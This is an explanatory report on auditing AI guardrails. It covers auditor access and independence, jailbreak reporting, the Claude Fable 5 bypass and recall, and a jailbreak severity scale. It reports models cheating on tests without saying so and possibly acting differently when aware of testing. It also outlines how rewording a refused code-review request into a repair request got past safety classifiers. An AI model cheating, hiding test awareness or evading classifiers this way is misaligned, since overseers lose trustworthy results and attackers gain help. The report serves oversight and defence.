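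Testers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it is aware of being tested, but the reasoning may omit them. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that Sol may have been less aware of being tested or may only have mentioned it less. AISI found that models often cheated without reasoning about it in writing. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI now combines an AI monitor with people who read the records, and says only that, to the best of its knowledge, no cheating has inflated its published results.

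Researchers also try to detect a model's awareness of being tested from its internal activity. They compare the activity when a prompt announces a test with the activity when it doesn't, and score the model by the difference. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found that the wording of the announcement changes both the score and the order in which models rank. Averaging over many wordings can correct this, but adding more test questions doesn't. A firm would need access to the model's internals to use this method.

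If the guardrail is built from a language model, the firm can run an easier check without such access by sending each forbidden conversation twice, once in an obvious test batch and once unmarked among ordinary requests. If the guardrail blocks 99% of the conversations in the test batch but 94% of the same conversations among ordinary requests, the firm should report the 94%. If the two rates match, the guardrail may behave the same whether or not it is being tested, or it may have detected the test both times.

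## What access and independence does an outside firm need?

An outside firm needs only an ordinary account to test a guardrail by hiding a few forbidden conversations among normal requests. Most other checks require something from the deployer, the filter's vendor or the model's maker. One of those companies usually also pays the firm and has a say in what it publishes.

### What an auditor can be given

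*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than *black-box* access, which lets them send inputs to a system and see only its outputs. *White-box* access adds the model's weights and internal activity, so the auditor can search for weaknesses directly or retrain the model to see what it can do. *Grey-box* access is anything in between. The paper also argues for access to the developer's documents, training data and internal test results.

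One of its objections is that a black-box auditor can't study the parts of a system separately. This matters a great deal for guardrails, because the auditor may be unable to tell the filter's blocks from the model's own refusals. Black-box tests are still the right way to find out what an outsider can do, since an outsider has no other access.

The company in the example wants a certificate for six claims: the specification captures the danger, the filter matches the specification, that filter is the one running, the filter works in ordinary use and under attack, the remaining risk is acceptable, and the first five claims stay true after updates. The table shows which kinds of access help verify each claim.

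| What the firm gets | Claims it helps to check | What the firm can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary account | The filter is running; it holds under attack | Attack the assistant as an outsider would, and send probes that only the filter would block |
| Filter verdicts and scores, and a switch to turn the filter off | The filter matches the specification; it holds under attack | Count the filter's errors separately from the model's, and see how narrowly it catches disguised requests |
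| The full policy text | The specification captures the danger | Ask independent chemists what is missing |
| The filter's training data | The filter matches the specification | Find topics with few examples, and keep test cases separate from training cases |
| Weights and internal activity | The filter holds under attack; the remaining risk is acceptable | Estimate rare failures, and look for signs that a model recognises tests |
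| Settings, version history and traffic logs | The tested filter is running; it holds in ordinary use; this stays true after updates | Find unfiltered routes and unannounced changes |
| Incident reports and records of decisions | The remaining risk is acceptable; this stays true after updates | See what got through before, and how quickly the company responded |
| Staff interviews | The tested filter is running; the remaining risk is acceptable | Compare what people do with what the documents say |

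An outside firm should be able to interview a company's staff as well as read its documents. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Scientific American that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, September 2026). Chiodo exaggerates, since a settings file can show whether a filter is on. But if the people who wrote the company's documents forgot about an old, unfiltered version of the assistant, the auditor may only find out about it by talking to an engineer who still uses it.

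The company can give its auditor access to its own settings and logs, but the vendor holds the filter's scores, training data and weights, and a third company may have made the model. The company should therefore negotiate the auditor's access before it buys the filter. Brundage and colleagues add that when a company builds on somebody else's model, an audit of the company is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too.

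Access can also be too limited to be useful. Before a model's release, testers often share one connection with a capped number of requests, and some have only days to work, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Suppose the cap is 500 requests a day for three days. If the filter blocks 1,500 forbidden requests in a row, the firm can put the filter's miss rate below 0.2%, well within the company's 1% limit. But if 59 human attackers share the same cap, each gets about eight attempts a day, which is too few to make use of 40 hours.

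The timing of access matters most for claims about the whole system. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. It calls for "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company with the same access as employees. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound for risks that arise before release. For the narrower claim that a filter blocks chemical-weapons requests, the version in service is the right one to test.

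### Four levels of assurance

An outside firm could report "we found no serious problem" after three weeks with ordinary access or after three years inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence to place in such a finding.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
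| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of the model, with safety classifiers on and off; a few internal documents | Glaring gaps and basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to internals, full safety cases, samples of logs, interviews across the company | Negligence, cherry-picked results, broken release rules | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
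| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models, staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, several independent teams, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden systems | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

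At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it. A firm could measure the chemical-weapons filter's error rates at this level, but it would mostly have to trust the company that users get the same filter. At AAL-2, the auditor checks that the systems it examined are the ones in use. For a single filter, a hardware attestation might establish this more cheaply.

The cost estimates are rough. They are for leading AI developers, so an audit of one filter should cost less. But the specification's attack test alone takes 59 testers 40 hours each, which would still cost $118,000 at a hypothetical wage of $50 an hour.

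In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They recommended it as a minimum for all leading AI developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They thought AAL-2 might be ready by the middle of the year. OpenAI's latest arrangements, announced in November, fall somewhere between the two. The nonprofit research lab Transluce will have six weeks, a typical length for AAL-1, but will see safety-case documents of the kind that AAL-2 requires. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

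The top two levels are not yet feasible, partly for technical reasons. To rule out a hidden copy of a model running without its filter, an auditor needs a trustworthy record of what all the company's chips have been doing, and nobody can yet produce one reliably at this scale. AAL-4 also requires mathematically verified record-keeping software and taking sample chips apart to look for tampering. Tools for sharing secrets safely are also at an early stage. Anthropic and AISI have tested secure enclaves that protect both sides' information, but only with small models outside normal service.

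The other obstacles are organisational. AAL-3 requires several accredited auditors and funding from outside the audited company, and the field still needs to build the institutions that would provide both. Brundage and colleagues suggested that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if large investments began soon. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out audits or would benefit from them, so its case for more auditing warrants a little caution. The scale is useful even to a sceptic, because it requires auditors to state what they took on trust.

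### Who pays, who chooses and who can publish

Good access doesn't help if the auditor is afraid to use it. In the example, the company hires the firm to get a certificate and can hire a more lenient firm next year. Brundage and colleagues say that payment should never depend on the audit's result, but they recognise that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still believe it must please the client to get future work or access.

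Refusing payment reduces the pressure on an outside firm to please the company it assesses, but doesn't eliminate it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce takes no fee, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Transluce also hopes to return in early 2027 for a broader assessment, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, since OpenAI controls that access.

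The audited company also tends to choose the auditor. OpenAI selected the four organisations in its programme. It must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are fair reasons to reject someone, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether a rejection had a worse motive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers all four good choices. He is less sure about the role of Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. He thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion.

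A client that sets the scope can get a favourable answer from an honest auditor. If the client asks only whether the filter misses less than 1% of forbidden requests, the auditor may never look at the service that has no filter. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

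Under its terms with OpenAI, Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to go further and draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company withholds something without a good reason, as financial auditors can.

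The publication terms need the closest reading. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information", a category that could include most of what an embedded auditor learns. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full version goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which sits above the company's managers.

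Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

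Such terms are not new or unique to OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes an earlier arrangement that let evaluators publish after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their work. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators, with the company keeping a similar right to redact their work. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves this right at the outset has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That goes too far, because an unredacted report on the chemical-weapons filter might include a working jailbreak. A better rule would let the company remove the jailbreak, but not the fact that the firm found one, how long that took, or whether the jailbreak still works.

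OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is reasonable for a jailbreak that still works, if there is a deadline. Without a deadline, a company could hold back a report by not fixing the fault.

Auditors also face pressures outside their contracts. Chiodo worries that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with a company's staff will find it hard to criticise their friends, and the law professor Lilian Edwards calls embedding auditors "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Some critics suspect the opposite bias, and *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophe. A public list of each auditor's funders, past employers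 and investments would help readers judge both complaints.

### "Employee-like access" and three dismissals

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack became public, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". That month, Huo reported for NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that there were many questions about the evaluation field's independence and the state of its science. The programme OpenAI announced in November was narrower than Altman had promised.

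NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so the employee couldn't report a problem discreetly this way.

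OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The programme still gives outsiders material they seldom see, including internal models and training records. One planned METR project is particularly relevant to guardrails because it would test the monitors OpenAI uses to catch misbehaviour by its models.

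In October, the month before the announcement, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. According to NPR, they later said they worried that the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators.

One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. When OpenAI announced the November programme, he wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors really get employee-level access. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

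The dismissals could make other staff more cautious about talking to outsiders, although the employees' worry doesn't show why OpenAI dismissed them. An employee who isn't sure what the rules allow will probably tell an auditor less. The company in the example should give its staff written permission to answer the firm's questions and specify exactly which information they can't share.

### Do companies act on what auditors find?

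Stephen Casper, the lead author of the 2024 paper, later worked on a study of what happens after an evaluation, the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026). It examined 449 reports by governments, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026, which contained 1,120 findings about leading models. The researchers classed 211 of these findings as possible safety hazards under AI companies' own published frameworks, and 179 of those met their criteria for significant risk.

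For 154 of the 179, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. A response counted only if the company made a change, such as altering the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and credited it to the finding. Of the 211 hazards, 40 led to a documented government policy response, and only one of those involved binding action.

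The 86% of serious findings counted as having no response may include faults that companies fixed quietly. Companies have reasons to keep quiet, including the risk of pointing attackers to users who haven't updated. The figure is therefore better evidence that outsiders can't tell whether companies act than that companies ignore findings. An audit contract can solve much of this problem by requiring the company to answer each finding in writing by a set date, and by funding the firm to repeat the test after the repair.

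Vague promises make it even harder to hold a company to account. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the documents in which AI companies explain how they will manage severe risks. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted every leading practice its competitors already use would score 54%, so the low scores aren't entirely due to an impossible standard.

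The frameworks have since become more complete, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still found that they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions. If a company promises only "appropriate safeguards", an auditor can rarely find that it broke the promise.

### Testers whom nobody invited

Many people who find jailbreaks have no contract with the developer, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that they often have no safe way to report what they find. Looking for harmful answers breaks most developers' usage rules. Some companies promise not to pursue people who report ordinary security faults in good faith (a *safe harbour*), but they often exclude jailbreaks from this protection. A tester who reports a chemical-weapons jailbreak may therefore be giving the company evidence that they broke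 its rules.

By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Both ran bug bounties, which pay people who find faults, for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers had to apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Anthropic's terms forbade participants to disclose jailbreaks outside the programme without consent, "even resolved ones", and OpenAI's NDA covered all prompts, answers and findings. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks does not require an NDA.

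These agreements are a particular problem when a jailbreak works on several companies' models, because they don't clearly allow the researcher to warn the other companies. If the vendor of the chemical-weapons filter used similar terms, someone who got past the filter might not be allowed to tell the companies that rely on it.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (which develops the Grok models) excluded jailbreaks from their reporting programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the address that Grok's developer gave for such reports. He described a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence of step-by-step instructions for a highly destructive chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply.

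This was one person's experience with one company, and both writers have a stake in better treatment of testers. But they also suggest that a company might prefer silence because a written record that it knew about a danger could help somebody sue it later. If so, a friendlier reporting form won't be enough, and the law may have to make ignoring a report riskier than answering it.

### Why developers limit access

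Developers have good reasons for some of these restrictions. A detailed jailbreak is useful to attackers until somebody fixes the flaw it exploits, and it may still work on other models afterwards. Even a list of chemical questions that a filter handles badly could help someone plan an attack. Developers also fear that an auditor who works for several competitors will carry ideas between them. Privacy or export laws may also stop developers from sharing some data.

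Auditors can also be attacked. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and used it to spend a large amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An auditor that held several companies' unreleased models or unpatched jailbreaks would attract better-equipped attackers.

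The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, accepts that outside assessments can confirm safety claims, supply missing expertise and make the methods more independent. But it recommends them "where appropriate", which leaves much of the decision to its members.

Other industries share secrets with outsiders under controlled conditions, and most of their methods would work for AI audits. Before a merger, a small "clean team" may study a rival's confidential data while staying out of any decision that the data could influence. An AI company could have auditors work on its premises or on monitored devices, and could split the work so that no single auditor sees everything. Brundage and colleagues add that the company shouldn't be able to watch the tests, because it could then train its filter on the test cases. Before entering secret test cases on the company's machines, an auditor should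 check that the company can't see them.

### Possible remedies

Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation scheme with several grades and separate specialities, which would help buyers identify competent AI auditors. But accreditation can only test auditors against methods the field has agreed on, and there are few of these. A first set of rules on working conditions, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and bars payment that depends on the result. Transluce will use AEF-1 to describe the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

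An "auditor of auditors" would deal with audit firms that pass every company. Brundage and colleagues model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed on US stock exchanges. The AI version would be a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw a firm's accreditation. This is probably the strongest remedy for companies shopping around for a lenient auditor, because a lenient auditor could lose its business. It would take time to set up, and its first inspectors would have to come from the same small pool of experts as the auditors.

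Changing who pays would remove the conflict more directly. For example, AI companies could pay into a common fund that an independent body uses to assign auditors. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, before the industry got used to paying its own auditors. Until then, an auditing firm can limit its dependence on any one client. Other fields use thresholds of 10% or 15% of annual fees from one client, though these may be too strict for a field with so few large clients. The company in the example could also sign a multi-year contract that it can't cancel because of a bad result.

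Safe harbours are easier to set up and could come sooner, because a developer can write one into its own terms without waiting for a law. The developer would promise not to close accounts or sue when people test in good faith, report what they find and keep dangerous details private. Brundage and colleagues would limit the protection to those who follow established good practice, so that a criminal couldn't escape liability by claiming to be a researcher. A safe harbour doesn't oblige the company to fix the problems that testers report.

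For that reason, Barton-Cooper and Gleave also propose a clearing house that would receive jailbreak reports year-round, grade them on a common scale, and warn every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The finder would stay silent for a limited period while the developers worked on a fix, and could then publish and receive credit and a reward. The clearing house would also publish how long each developer took, which would supply much of the evidence that the Belfer researchers couldn't find.

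Computer security has had a similar clearing house since 1988, when a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute began to take reports of software faults and arrange repairs between companies. A clearing house for jailbreaks would be harder to run, because developers can't always remove a jailbreak with a single patch, and a store of unfixed ones would need very good security. It would also face the payment problem, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the AI companies to fund the rewards. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the existing centre, but the tool can't make a developer respond.

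## What happened when outsiders found a fault in Claude Fable 5's safeguards?

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest public model. The US government responded with an order that took the model offline for nearly three weeks. People argued about how much the technique mattered, though hardly anyone disputed that it worked. Almost nobody outside the dispute had the evidence to judge its importance.

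### What Anthropic had claimed

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Mythos 5 went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems, because Anthropic considered its hacking abilities too dangerous for general release. Everyone else got Fable 5, which has classifiers that check for requests about hacking and some other topics. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead.

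The launch therefore depended heavily on a guardrail. In the system card for the two models, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 was far better than Opus 4.8 at skills such as developing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. Fable 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks because its classifiers passed them to Opus 4.8. This amounts to a testable claim about the whole system: an attacker should get no more help with hacking from Fable than from Opus.

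In the launch announcement, Anthropic said that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. It also said that Fable had complied with none of an outside partner's harmful single requests, with or without 30 public jailbreak techniques. In Anthropic's own tests, the classifiers stopped all progress on a set of hacking tasks, but those tests included no attempts to evade the classifiers. The company said that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to catch.

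AISI had the most worrying result. The announcement said only that the institute had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak in a brief testing window. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from a Washington think tank, reports from the model's documentation that AISI had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Three days after the launch, Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. That may have been accurate, since a jailbreak can work on a long task without working on most requests. But someone who read only that statement would have thought AISI had more trouble beating the safeguards than it did.

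### From a report to a shutdown

Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, described its technique in an unpublished paper. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fix this code* that Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, to review the paper. Moussouris wrote that the researchers gave Fable code with known or planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems, but it produced repairs when the researchers worded the request differently. They then turned its output, partly by hand, into scripts that tested the repairs. A model has to find a flaw to repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to learn where the flaws are.

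Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned the White House about the matter. On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The government cited a "national security threat" but gave no details.

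The formal order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. The government used export-control law to bar all foreign nationals from both models, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. CNAS describes the order as the government's first use of these powers to restrict an AI model.

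The two sides gave conflicting accounts of the talks. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source close to the company said in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Anthropic had received no details and had never refused to fix anything.

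### How serious was the fault?

Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* explains why they might worry. Anthropic itself had judged the model too risky to release without safeguards, so if the safeguards break easily, Fable carries the same risk. A simple rewording had got past the classifiers, so officials could reasonably wonder what a more sophisticated one would do.

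Anthropic called the finding narrow. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it suspected that no provider could currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if a finding like this were enough for a recall, the industry would have to almost entirely stop releasing leading models.

Anthropic published its main evidence on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all found the same flaws that Amazon's paper reported Fable finding. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

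If this comparison is right, the classifiers missed something they were supposed to block, but this did not refute the larger claim, because an attacker got nothing from Fable that Opus would not have provided. To refute it, the government would have needed a case in which the bypass produced something only a Mythos-level model could do, and neither side has reported one.

Anthropic's account changed, though. On 12 June it described the technique as finding a few minor, known flaws and did not mention exploit code. The difference matters under the detailed list Anthropic published in July of what Fable's classifiers should and should not block. The list treats repairing simple flaws as benign, finding flaws that other models can also find as low-risk, and developing exploits as high-risk work to be blocked for now. Amazon's technique seems to have involved all three. If Anthropic had published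 the list at launch, outsiders could have worked out which part of Amazon's result counted as a failure.

### What outsiders could check

The government's letter gave no specifics, and Amazon told reporters that it does not share the details of its discussions with governments. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official later said that the government ran its own tests once it became apparent that the issue needed attention. It is unclear from that statement whether the tests came before or after the order. The Center for AI Safety noted that officials had also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to stop publishing its model evaluations.

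Anthropic described the technique and named the models in its comparison, but it did not publish the code Amazon used. Outsiders could give other models flawed code and confirm that they repair it, but could not run the same test on Fable because the suspension had removed their access to it.

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper on Amazon's findings. She argued that the technique was not a guardrail bypass, because defenders need models to repair code and test the repairs. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls and arguing that other models were just as capable of this work. Moussouris was one of them, but by her account the other signatories had not read the paper, so their letter is good evidence about what other models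 can do but not about what Amazon found.

Each side also had reasons to distrust the other's judgement. Anthropic had chosen Moussouris and given her the paper. Kahn cites an Axios report that the administration considered her a "radical Democrat", though she sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that the administration was openly hostile to Anthropic, and he questioned whether objective security concerns had motivated the order. A reviewer whom both sides had accepted before the launch could have read the paper and repeated the test on several models, probably within days.

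### What changed before Fable returned

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's paper. The company says the classifier stops the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that the answers in the remaining cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic did not say how many cases it had tested, how much the false-positive rate had risen, or what the detection rate was for variations on the technique. The detection rate matters most because the researchers had got past the original classifiers by rewording a request. The clean result for Fable 5 in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* four weeks later doesn't provide that rate, because FAR.AI was looking for universal jailbreaks.

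CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agree that both are "extraordinarily strong", but this is a secondhand summary of a government test. Because that description also covers the old safeguards, it doesn't explain what the repair had to achieve before the government would lift its order.

The repair may also have made little difference to attackers. When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and Anthropic says Opus can find the same flaws. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The extra false alarms support her prediction about defenders. After Fable returned, she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

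Neither side published a standard for deciding when the fault was fixed. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported in mid-June that one option was to make the models impossible to jailbreak, which may not be achievable. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said that otherwise an "attitude fix" at Anthropic might be enough.

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, on 26 June, when the government let a set of approved US organisations use it again. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. These promises could improve future testing, but they are not evidence that anyone had repaired Fable.

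### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic concluded that companies and governments need a common way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. In early July it published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which covers only hacking. Developers could use it to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments to decide when to act. Anthropic wrote the draft with feedback from the government and industry partners. It had named Amazon, Microsoft and Google as partners in the project. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the idea with CVSS, a system that security teams have used for about two decades to score software flaws.

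The levels run from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four factors, and the last column of the table is a rough attempt to apply them to Amazon's technique.

| Factor | Low score | High score | Amazon's technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do as much | The output greatly speeds up experts | None on Anthropic's evidence; officials disagreed |
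| Breadth | Works on a single flaw | Works on many targets and kinds of attack | Several flaws, but one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponization | Takes skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try | Simple wording, then several manual steps |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public | Low at first, high once the press described it |

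The grader adds the four scores to get a provisional level. The grader may then raise the level, for example if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, but may not lower it. If the score for capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use.

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score zero for capability gain, and the scoring would stop there. If officials had given it even one point, the other three factors would have counted too, and the level could have been much higher. The scale would have shown the two sides exactly where they disagreed, but somebody would still have had to compare Fable's output with other models' output to settle the disagreement.

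The result of that comparison also changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw that month, when supposedly no other tool could, would receive a serious grade. The same jailbreak would get CJS-0 today because every scanner now detects it.

This is a sensible way to decide whether to withdraw one model, since withdrawing it wouldn't stop attackers who can switch to another. But a grade measures what a jailbreak adds to the existing danger, so a low grade doesn't show that the total danger is acceptable. If a company released a powerful model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of other companies' models would get lower grades, even though the world had become more dangerous.

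The discoverability score has a similar weakness. A jailbreak scores zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, so a developer that makes its testers sign non-disclosure agreements can also get lower grades. The lower grade is fair as long as nobody else finds the jailbreak, but a developer can't easily know whether somebody has.

### Who should decide the grade?

Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how to respond to jailbreaks of its own models. A developer can make a first assessment quickly because it knows the model and can search its logs for signs of attack. But it has a reason to choose a low grade, which could spare it an expensive repair or a recall. The rule against lowering a grade offers little protection if the first scores are too low. Capability gain, the most important score, also leaves the most room for judgement.

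Developers already describe their own models in these terms. In its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". If "critical" means the top level of the scale, the statement would still be true of a model with several jailbreaks one level down.

CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and grade it on four factors: how many kinds of request it works on, whether it works in long agent tasks as well as single exchanges, how dangerous the results are, and how many people could obtain it. The second factor would have reflected AISI's progress from single exchanges to agent tasks, which Anthropic's draft doesn't score separately.

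A government grader would have no product to protect, but in the Fable case the government was a party to the dispute. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, so a grade from CAISI would probably not have satisfied Senator Warner. The clearing house that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would be more independent of both sides, but it does not exist yet.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, proposed a rating system that also resembles CVSS. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the system grades a jailbreak by how much capability it adds, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. A shared scale would make grades easier to compare between companies, but a developer could still grade jailbreaks of its own models leniently.

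The company with the chemical-weapons filter could deal with this problem in its contracts. Suppose a tester gets part of a production route out of the assistant, and the vendor replies that any textbook contains as much. The outside firm can measure breadth by trying the same trick on other requests, and ease of use by counting the attempts it takes. To measure capability gain, it could put the same question to other assistants, collect what the textbooks contain, and have chemists compare the answers without knowing their sources. Before testing starts, the parties should agree on which assistants and books to include, who chooses the chemists, and which grade would require the company to switch the assistant off.

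## Who can certify a guardrail, and how long does a certificate hold?

The company with the chemical-weapons filter has a specification, test results and an agreed way to grade faults. It still needs someone to sign the certificate. Several organisations sign documents about the safety of AI systems, but none of the best-known schemes certifies that a specific filter misses less than a stated share of forbidden requests.

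### Who signs what today

Government institutes do some of the hardest testing. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, attack the safeguards of leading models, but neither issues certificates or sells tests to ordinary deployers. The public sometimes learns their findings only from the developer. CAISI's favourable view of Fable 5's safeguards, for example, came out in an Anthropic announcement.

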